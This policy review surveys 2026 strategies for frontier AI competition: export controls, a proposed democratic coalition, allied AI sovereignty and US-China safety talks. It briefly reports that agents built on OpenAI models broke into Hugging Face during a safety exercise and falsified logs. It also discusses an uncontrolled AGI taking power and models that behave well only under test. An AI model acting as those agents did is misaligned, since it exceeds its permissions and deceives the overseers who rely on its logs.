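- It should punish distillation by Chinese companies, for example through a law that makes clear the practice is illegal, and help American developers to share information about it.
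- It should keep promoting exports of American AI.

BIS partly met the first request with its offshore computing rule in November. None of the requests would require developers to submit to safety tests or require Washington to share control with an ally. In the favourable scenario, every leading AI developer is American. Anthropic does not say what authority the allies in the chip supply chain would get in return for their role.

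### Binding tests and terms of membership

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding tests and a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. Until then Anthropic had campaigned mainly for transparency, supporting laws in California, New York and Illinois on the principle that developers should disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei says that detailed rules might have missed the dangers in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form they would take. By 2026 he thought Mythos Preview had made this clear for cyberattacks, and he expected biological risks to follow soon.

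Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report incidents promptly.

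Amodei wants the coalition's members to coordinate these rules, so that companies face compatible standards and regulators learn from each other. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. They would also help defend one another, spread the economic benefits, and reject using AI for repression. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The first members would be democracies, but other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would.

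These terms differ from current American policy, under which the UAE qualifies for American chips through its capital, electricity and security promises. Amodei's coalition would also have to consider how the Emirati government uses AI on its own population. He criticises treating AI as a branch of trade policy whose aim is to "diffuse our technology stack around the world". That criticism is in tension with Anthropic's request, a month earlier, that the administration promote American AI exports. The two positions are consistent if exports are a reward for joining the coalition, but under the American AI Exports Program the Commerce Department may approve a package for any market.

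### Anthropic's interest

Anthropic stands to gain from nearly every part of this programme. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, measures against distillation would protect its main product from imitators, and export promotion would bring it customers. The mutual defence that Amodei proposes would create government demand for AI in cyberdefence, intelligence and weapons research.

According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, critics of Amodei's January 2026 essay pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Others accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. Compulsory tests might limit competition, since a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a newcomer, although the compute threshold would exempt small developers.

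Other companies had profited from the idea of an AI race with China before Anthropic adopted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale, another AI company, won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

Part of the programme could hurt Anthropic, since a government with the power to block dangerous models could block Anthropic's. A company that wanted only to hamper China could have made just the three requests of May. The proposals also have supporters outside the company, but they are a small, connected group. Matheny runs RAND, whose forthcoming paper Amodei cited in 2024, and both Matheny and Cuéllar commented on drafts of the June 2026 essay. The agreement between the Hoover plan and Amodei's essays is therefore weaker evidence than if they had been written independently.

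### Countries left outside

Some of Amodei's critics welcome his domestic proposals. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, supports binding tests but objects to the plan for a coalition. A biological weapon designed with AI, or a system that escaped human control, would threaten people whether or not their government was a member. Ryan therefore argues that effective rules need verification, meaning that inspectors can see what is happening wherever the danger lies, and legitimacy, meaning that those who must obey the rules have helped to shape them, and that a closed coalition would struggle to provide either.

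Ryan adds that developing countries with weak hospitals and poor cyberdefences are among the most exposed to these dangers, yet they appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. This is especially awkward for democracies, because their claim to write the rules rests on democratic legitimacy, which they weaken by writing rules for people they have shut out. He prefers the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He wants the United Nations to start work on verification, the most exposed countries to help set testing standards, and a body broader than any coalition to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

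A defender can answer that universal agreements are slow and often fail. Zelikow and colleagues call the record of the biological and chemical weapons conventions discouraging, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement. Amodei thinks "powerful AI" may be a year or two away. Ryan himself notes that in 2001 the United States walked away from a decade of talks on verifying the biological weapons ban, though he concludes that work on verification should start early. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also less equal than he suggests, since it let five states keep their weapons while the others promised never to acquire any.

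The defender's point about speed is strong. The claim that anyone may eventually join is a weaker defence of the coalition, because the founders would set the standards and later arrivals could only accept them or stay out. Amodei wants staying out to become "less and less attractive", while Zelikow and colleagues warned against formalising a division between "haves" and "have nots". A coalition could meet part of Ryan's objection by giving outsiders seats on the bodies that write testing standards, without sharing any chips. It still could not inspect Chinese laboratories without China's consent, but the United Nations could not do so either.

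### What the strategy depends on

The entente works only if compute largely decides how capable a country's models are, and its advocates argue that it does. Anthropic points to more than a decade in which models improved as developers used more compute, and agrees with Egan that better methods depend on compute too. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. Amodei has not treated Chinese successes as evidence against the controls. In early 2025 he said that DeepSeek's releases made them "even more existentially important", as quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He could presumably have cited a Chinese failure as proof that the controls worked. A fairer test would be whether the gap in model capability widens after Washington closes the loopholes.

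The advocates also argue, less convincingly, that democracies can hold the lead. Anthropic expects the lead to reinforce itself as AI systems help build their successors. Zelikow and colleagues were less sure, and thought China's weakness in computing power was probably temporary. Even a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability might not be enough for the military part of the plan. When Amodei compares a country with powerful AI to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen, he imagines a rival without such AI, or one three years behind.

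Anthropic's May paper largely assumes that democracies would use their advantage well, but Amodei is more worried. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it "deeply unclear" whether our political systems are mature enough for such power. In June he warned of automated drones that would obey unlawful orders, and proposed banning fully autonomous weapons at home. He also wants to stop the government from buying personal data in bulk to analyse it, which American law allows. Coalition members would need similar safeguards, so the United States would have to change its law to meet his conditions. The magazine Current Affairs rejects the division between good democracies and bad autocracies as simplistic, and attacks Amodei for supplying the American military under President Trump.

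The advocates give the least support for their assumption that the coalition would stay together. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead attracts allies, who then strengthen it. Amodei also relies on making membership attractive, but he does not explain what would happen if a member sold equipment to China against the others' wishes, or if the United States withheld a model from its partners.

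In *Allies and partners*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Scott and Pan (2026) report that allies already fear an American "kill switch". They recommend that Washington build systems from both American and allied technology, write the security standards jointly, and give partners better assurances that their services will continue in a crisis. In early 2026 they still considered allied governments favouring local suppliers over American ones more a risk than a reality. Eleven days after the paper appeared on 1 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter, which made no exception for citizens of allied democracies.

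## The case for allied independence

When Anthropic shut down its models in June 2026, customers in allied countries lost access like everyone else, usually with no remedy in their contracts. Within a week, politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders had joined calls for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The scholars who have developed this position argue that whoever produces frontier models can withdraw them, so an ally needs either some capacity of its own or a guarantee it can enforce. They do not want a break with the United States. They write mostly about "middle powers", wealthy and influential countries that cannot match the United States or China.

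### Hubs and chokepoints

The theory behind the position predates the shutdown. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that global networks tend to concentrate power. Many scholars of globalisation had expected trade to spread power, since countries that depend on one another have reason not to harm each other.

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. As most economic networks grow, a few nodes become hubs that everyone else depends on. This happens because new users prefer a service that many others already use, and the operators of the busiest nodes learn the most from what passes through them. Even a challenger with a better product has to persuade many users to switch at the same time. Most hubs are in rich industrial countries, above all the United States.

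Companies build hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over a hub can exploit it. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either gives it a bargaining advantage over others in the network (Drezner, 2020, *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*).

The government also needs suitable laws and agencies. By 2019 Washington and its allies, if they agreed, could both monitor payments and cut off banks through SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. On the internet, American intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of data from American companies, but no agency could make those companies cut foreigners off.

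The letter to Anthropic filled that gap in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the hub as a handful of models and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, and the letter as the closing of a chokepoint. Before the letter, using American software remotely from abroad had not generally counted as an export. A hosted model also makes surveillance possible, because every question passes through the provider's machines. According to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), Washington may later give different allies delayed, limited or monitored versions of the same model. The provider can also change a hosted model at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft stays much as it was when delivered.

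Using a chokepoint weakens it in the long run. States stay in a network while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and each time a government exploits its hub, other users see how staying might harm them. After Washington moved to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman, following Drezner, thought the United States had more to fear from its allies leaving, because they control important hubs or could credibly build alternatives.

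The theory does not predict how soon anyone will leave, or whether they will have an alternative. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market without a chokepoint, because it has too many sellers for one state to control. Open-weight models could make the AI market more like the oil market.

In *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, Dubach responds to the objection that a country gains from information technology by applying it and does not need to create it. Dubach agrees that Europe applies technology well, but argues that the objection depends on models and chips staying on sale at world prices whatever the politics.

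### Why Europe built Galileo

Europe has gone through this before with satellite navigation. By the mid-1990s pilots, surveyors and motorists around the world relied on the Global Positioning System (GPS), which belonged to the US Department of Defense. Hein, a German engineer who took part in the later negotiations with Washington, recalls in *Inside Galileo* that the Pentagon deliberately blurred the civilian signal so that it was accurate only to about 100 metres. The European Space Agency complained in *Why Europe needs Galileo* that the military operators of GPS and its Russian counterpart did not guarantee uninterrupted service. Jacques Chirac, the French president, said that without its own system, Galileo, Europe would become an "American vassal".

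The United States tried to stop Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers that Galileo's signals might overlap with a planned American military signal and harm NATO operations. European transport ministers approved the project anyway in March 2002. *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis 2004) reports that by 2003 the Americans had accepted that they could not prevent Galileo, and then negotiated to make it compatible with GPS. Europe agreed to protect the American military signal, and the United States agreed to adopt the European signal structure for future civilian use.

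A credible plan to build an independent system can improve the terms on which allies use an existing one. Europe benefited from its plans for Galileo before it had launched a single satellite. The White House stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, well ahead of its 2006 deadline, partly because it feared that the practice would encourage other countries to build their own systems. An American colleague later told Hein that Galileo had been the best investment in GPS.

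But Galileo was slow and expensive. Hein describes governments arriving in Brussels with "wish lists" of work for their own industries. By 2009 the programme was five years late and €2.25 billion over its original €3.33 billion estimate, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program*. Operations began in 2016, eight years behind the original plan, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*.

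The comparison supports the motive for allied independence better than its feasibility. Lewis put the likelihood of the United States switching off GPS for Europe at nil, whereas Washington has already cut allies off from AI models. But satellite navigation changes slowly enough that Galileo was still useful after an eight-year delay, while an AI model that arrived eight years late would have little value as a frontier model.

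### What a middle power can control

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey published their paper in August 2026, before it had been peer reviewed. They treat sovereignty as a set of separate capabilities and ask which ones a country can afford.

Almost no one can afford to train a frontier model. The cost of the final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. These are rough estimates, and some come from a consultancy's web page.

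At the eight-month halving rate mentioned earlier, the cost of matching an older model falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Given this decline and the growth in frontier costs, a rough calculation suggests that a country with a fixed training budget could match a newer model every year but would fall another five to seven months behind the frontier each year. The gap would grow more slowly if chips became cheaper, and more quickly if the country had difficulty learning new methods.

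Other kinds of control cost far less:

| What the country controls | What it pays for | Indicative cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running models | Domestic data centres that serve open-weight or licensed models to government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and deployment | Legal authority over national data and the power to audit systems in use | Modest, mainly legal and institutional |
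| National models | Further training of open-weight models for local languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and people who can run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Woodward and Rogoyski build a six-part strategy around these capabilities:

- Governments negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if service stops.
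- They run models for sensitive work on computers at home.
- They keep open-weight models as a fallback, store the weights themselves and regularly rehearse the switch from an American service.
- They pool computing capacity with their neighbours.
- They train skilled people and give them reasons to stay.
- They keep patching software and protecting passwords, because attackers who use AI still mostly exploit basic weaknesses.

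Allies' access to frontier AI depends entirely on the guarantees, the part of the strategy they control least. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves write that assurances about GPS "are never fully credible". A guarantee is more credible if the ally could withhold something in return, such as Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip production or Gulf capital. Chicago Policy Review adds that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington feels to reproduce its work at home. It proposes a bargain in which allies accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology on, and the United States treats withdrawing access as an emergency measure. That would make sudden shutdowns less likely, but Washington would still decide what counts as an emergency.

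### What governments are building

Most programmes already follow the cheaper course. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of calculations a second) within a year of the government's January 2025 action plan. In April 2026 the government began a £500 million programme to invest in domestic AI companies. Its £1.1 billion hardware plan, published in June, includes a £750 million supercomputer due in 2030. A group of British companies is building an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of the power of a frontier training cluster.

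The European Union's InvestAI programme is far larger and aims to mobilise €200 billion. It would help pay for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has produced its own open-weight models, Falcon. Japan is funding selected domestic models and computing capacity as a fallback while it stays in global supply chains. Together, Japan and the UAE account for more than two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, according to the Sovereign AI Index, a CNAS survey on which Woodward and Rogoyski rely.

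Much of this spending still goes to American companies. In the CNAS survey, about 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A country that replaces an American cloud service with its own data centre usually still buys American chips for it. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* points out that complete independence is unrealistic for any country, because even the United States and China cannot develop AI entirely alone.

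Some governments try to protect themselves by dealing with several powers at once. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes how ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, works with Washington on technical standards, with Beijing on its global governance initiative and India on infrastructure. ASEAN is also building its own cybersecurity capability, reasoning that a power whose AI ran its members' critical infrastructure would gain leverage over their strategic choices.

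### Whether pooling can reach the frontier

The EU has the best chance of reaching the frontier by pooling resources. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, chips and buildings for five gigafactories would cost $15 billion to $25 billion, well within the InvestAI target. Each site would be about as large as a frontier training cluster of 2026. But all five together would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips, fewer than the 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single SpaceXAI data centre.

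Keeping up would be harder than catching up once. European industry pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry, and the EU has neither an integrated capital market nor a single buyer that could pay for successive generations of models. A delay would also be more expensive than it was with Galileo. If training costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a five-year delay would multiply them by about 80. Growth may slow before then, since power and capital are becoming scarce in the United States too, but Europe would still need a steady supply of imported chips, which Washington can restrict.

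Pooled capacity is therefore more likely to produce good models some way behind the frontier than to match the leaders. Such models are good enough for most of the economy and for much of cyberdefence, such as sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first. They would provide very little protection if even a short lead in capability brought a decisive military advantage.

### The Chinese hedge

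Allies can get a fallback most quickly by downloading an open-weight model, and Chinese companies publish the strongest ones. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

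The gap in cyberdefence is still wide. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 recent flaws in browser software. It never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them.

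Evidence that allies are moving to Chinese models is much weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of companies backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, in which nearly half of those that replied ran most of their workloads on open-weight models. The figure covers open-weight models from every country, and the companies mostly ran them through American hosting firms or on their own hardware. It also comes from a letter, supported by Y Combinator, that lobbied against restrictions on such models. The survey shows that open-weight models are good enough for commercial use, but it does not measure adoption by allied governments.

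No government can recall model weights that a country has already stored, but the country still needs hardware to run them. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold, and Moonshot recommends systems of 64 or more AI chips. A company that uses the model through a hosting service can lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did.

Access to future Chinese open-weight models is less certain than access to those already stored. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing them, for example after somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A stored model would then become outdated, just as a domestic model that trails the frontier would. American policy could also restrict access. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others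 published a defence of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to those who run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to those models. If Washington extended such limits to allies, it would have power over both an ally's main supplier and its fallback.

Chicago Policy Review warns that turning to the Chinese AI ecosystem would replace dependence on the United States with a deeper dependence that is harder to contest. This is a strong objection to relying on Chinese cloud services or a steady flow of new Chinese models. It applies much less to a stored copy of a Chinese model that runs on a country's own computers, if its engineers can test the model and remove what they do not trust.

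Some supporters of independence also want to use it for diplomacy. Franklin (2026) argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that European governments more independent of Washington would be more credible in Beijing, and could press both the United States and China for safety measures such as mandatory reporting of AI incidents. They could make compliance a condition of access to their markets. The argument rests heavily on hope, as Franklin admits, because a government that needs a foreign model for its own cyberdefence will hesitate to block that model from its market.

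## The case for restraint and agreement with China

Supporters of American leadership, a democratic bloc or allied independence all assume that a country gains by being ahead in frontier AI, or at least by not falling far behind. A smaller group of AI safety researchers, philosophers and China specialists thinks trying to win is the main danger. In their view, competition pushes the United States and China to build systems faster than anyone learns to control them. They want both governments to hold back and agree on common rules.

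### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, whose research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has worked on AI safety since 2017, made the best-known version of this argument in October 2024. He wrote *The Hopium Wars*, subtitled "the AGI Entente Delusion", in reply to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. His argument runs as follows:

1. If the democracies rush to build AGI, China will almost certainly do the same, and both sides will cut corners on safety.
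2. At that pace, AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it or give it reliable goals.
3. An AGI that nobody controls could take power from every human government, including the one whose companies built it.
4. The country that finishes first therefore loses along with everyone else.

Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose heavily if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

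The argument requires only that AGI arrive before a method of controlling it, whenever that happens. Tegmark gives several reasons to expect that order. Developers mostly train models not to produce harmful text, which may hide a bad goal without removing it. The first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, tools and other programs, and he considered research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. Companies also spent much less on control than on capability. He challenged his critics to publish a plan for controlling a hybrid AGI. He did not believe that companies were keeping such plans secret, because a company that lost the race would rather see its rivals use its plan than see uncontrolled machines take over.

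These are good reasons to think that nobody had solved the problem in 2024, but they do not show that nobody will solve it in time. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. This gives Tegmark some support, since developers evidently cannot yet rely on their agents to stay within limits. But OpenAI could still contain these agents, whereas Tegmark's third step requires a system that nobody can stop.

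Amodei agrees that AI could take over, but expects developers to keep control. A commenter on Tegmark's essay pointed out another disagreement, over whether losing control of AI is a greater risk than a lasting dictatorship equipped with it. Someone who mainly fears the dictatorship may accept a modest risk of losing control to keep Beijing from leading. Tegmark's argument will persuade that person only if the risk of losing control is high.

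Tegmark would still encourage the development of "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Each country would set binding safety standards for these tools, as it does for medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to meet numerical standards like those for jet engines, which must fail less than once in a million hours. For systems that might escape control, the standards would cover development as well as release.

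He expects governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty. Washington and Beijing could then align their rules and press other countries to follow, so that companies could not move to countries with weaker rules. This expectation of self-interest is the least secure part of his plan, because a government will see restraint as in its interest only if it believes that AGI is uncontrollable. If Washington believed this and Beijing did not, American standards would hold back only American companies.

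### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for defence can look aggressive to its neighbours. They arm in response, the first state takes this as proof of hostile intent, and all end up less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and Current Affairs criticises Amodei for ignoring it. The magazine also says his word "entente" recalls the alliances before 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war.

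The US and Chinese governments can each describe their own restrictions on AI models as defensive and the other's as hostile. The Georgetown scholar Mark MacCarthy explains in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that US officials restricted American models partly because they suspected that Chinese users might turn them against American infrastructure. Chinese leaders had the same fear in reverse. Their officials told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would allow American surveillance, and moved towards requiring China's most capable models to be closed.

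The security dilemma best explains conflicts between states that want only to be safe. Current Affairs argues that China is such a state, on the grounds that repression at home does not make a country a threat abroad and that the United States has a much worse record of using force. But its argument leaves out Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and where TSMC is based. If Beijing might use better AI to take the island, American caution is not simply a misunderstanding. The dilemma would still make matters worse, because governments with a real quarrel can also misread each other's defences.

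### Two games

Babic and Wong (2026), two scholars at the University of Hong Kong, describe the contest as a stag hunt in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no hunter gains by changing course alone, but everyone prefers the stag. For the United States and China, the stag represents both avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as escalating a crisis after overestimating the other side, and gaining from commercial AI.

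Babic and Wong base their argument on the fact that many people can use the same model at once. Anyone can run DeepSeek's published models, for example, without taking them away from anyone else. But military superiority can't be shared this way, because one side can have it only if the other lacks it.

Whether the contest is a stag hunt depends on how much each side values the possible outcomes. Babic and Wong give no numbers, but a simple example shows why these values matter. The first number in each cell is the value to the United States, and the second is the value to China.

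| | China restrains itself | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose Washington thinks China will restrain itself with probability p. American restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is worth at least as much as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. If Washington is only 60 per cent confident, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

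If the value of racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from restraint at every probability. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. An agreement could solve the problem only by making cheating less rewarding, for example through early detection and penalties. Trust does not solve it, because a government certain of the other's restraint would still gain by racing.

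Advocates of American leadership and of the democratic bloc believe something close to the second version. They expect winning to bring a large and lasting advantage, and they trust their own side to use it well. Babic and Wong think winning alone is worth less than cooperation. Tegmark's payoffs resemble neither version, since he thinks a race to AGI by either country would end in disaster for both. If every outcome that involves a race has a payoff of 0, restraint is the better choice whenever there is any chance that the other side will hold back too. But a country that held back would still face disaster if the other went ahead, so a government that agreed with Tegmark would also want to stop its rival.

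The first version depends heavily on how likely China is to hold back. American officials often say that China would carry on if the United States slowed down. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin called that claim "complete BS" in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations.

### What China already regulates

Advocates of an agreement point out that Beijing already makes AI companies seek approval. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* reports that since 2023, developers have had to file all public-facing models with regulators before launch, a process that includes a security assessment. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the number filed by the end of 2025 at more than 700. Qian examined over 6,000 registry records, but the registry consists of several datasets sorted by type of service and regulatory concern, so the two figures probably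 refer to different things. She concludes from the records that Chinese AI is more of a free-for-all than a state-directed sprint to AGI.

The filing system shows that the Chinese state can make its companies wait for permission, a power that any agreement would require. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts therefore ask why Americans present themselves as the leaders on AI safety. Americans reply that state laws, such as California's SB 53, and existing federal consumer protection rules also apply to AI.

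MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt its reviews to cover the dangers of frontier models, but so far they have mainly controlled what models tell the public. The Geopolitechs article, whose author has taken part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, reports that Chinese policymakers and companies concentrated on content rules, copyright, human-like chatbots and American chip controls. The Americans worried mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

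The number of filings is therefore weak evidence that Chinese laboratories test their models for dangerous abilities. Published test results would be much better evidence, but advocates of an agreement have few to cite. The detailed public figures on Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks came from the British and American testing institutes.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their industry. Some Americans complained afterwards that the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats and generalists who did not seriously discuss frontier risks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) records that the two countries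 also committed, before Trump returned to office in January 2025, to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI safety then largely stopped.

Talks between the US and China on AI resumed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. A model that can find and exploit software flaws would be dangerous if criminals in either country had it. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep such models from non-state actors.

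The presidents met again in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, without saying how he measured it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would need each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan, who also spoke to VOA, suggested a threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Without agencies that can test models and follow up on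 reports, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most specific result was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said on television the next day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

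VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. China's account was more general. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

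They may also give up little by making the promise. Tegmark had already observed that military leaders do not want to lose control of their technology. The harder problem is that a commander under pressure may approve whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that this could happen unless governments define which decisions humans must make, and that China's military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

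Neither government appears to have published an account of the separate round of talks planned for November, or of any exchange on testing methods. Trump said after the meeting that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, although he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The American rule on offshore computing took effect on the day the presidents met, as bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. The year's three summits produced a plan for exchanging warnings and an oral promise about weapons, but no limit on what either country may build.

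### A proposed agreement and how to check it

MacCarthy proposes a more demanding arrangement based on testing models before release. A neutral technical body would set standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test each model against these standards and certify it if it passed. The rule would apply to both American and Chinese models, whether open or closed.

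Since nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, the United States would enforce the rule through distributors. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could not host a foreign open-weight model without a certificate. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one. MacCarthy would start more modestly, by having the two governments share information about risks and testing methods.

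Both countries have a commercial reason to take part. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open-weight models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models. If Washington banned Chinese models, their developers could lose these customers and American companies could lose cheap suppliers. Certification would give both governments an alternative to a ban.

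Compliance would also be fairly easy to check. Auditors could test a finished model without entering a laboratory, by giving it tasks and examining its answers (black-box testing). They could test an open-weight model without the developer's help. If a Chinese company refused to cooperate, American distributors could refuse to carry its model.

A model can behave well in a test and badly afterwards, and Tegmark doubts that black-box tests are adequate. White-box inspection, in which inspectors see the weights, training data and code, could reveal more. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts worry that this inspection would be used for spying, and Beijing would probably consider deep inspection unacceptable. American developers would have similar reasons to keep Chinese inspectors away from their weights.

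MacCarthy's certificates would also miss any model that a company or an army kept for its own use. That gap matters little for ordinary trade in AI, but it could defeat an agreement meant to prevent the "suicide race" Tegmark describes. Tegmark's standards would apply while developers were still building a system, so verifying them would require access that neither country has offered.

### Would a lead help?

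Critics of restraint argue that China will accept such access, or any real limit, only under pressure. McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. In panel remarks quoted by VOA, he said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. On this view, a wider American lead in model capability would give Beijing more reason to make a deal.

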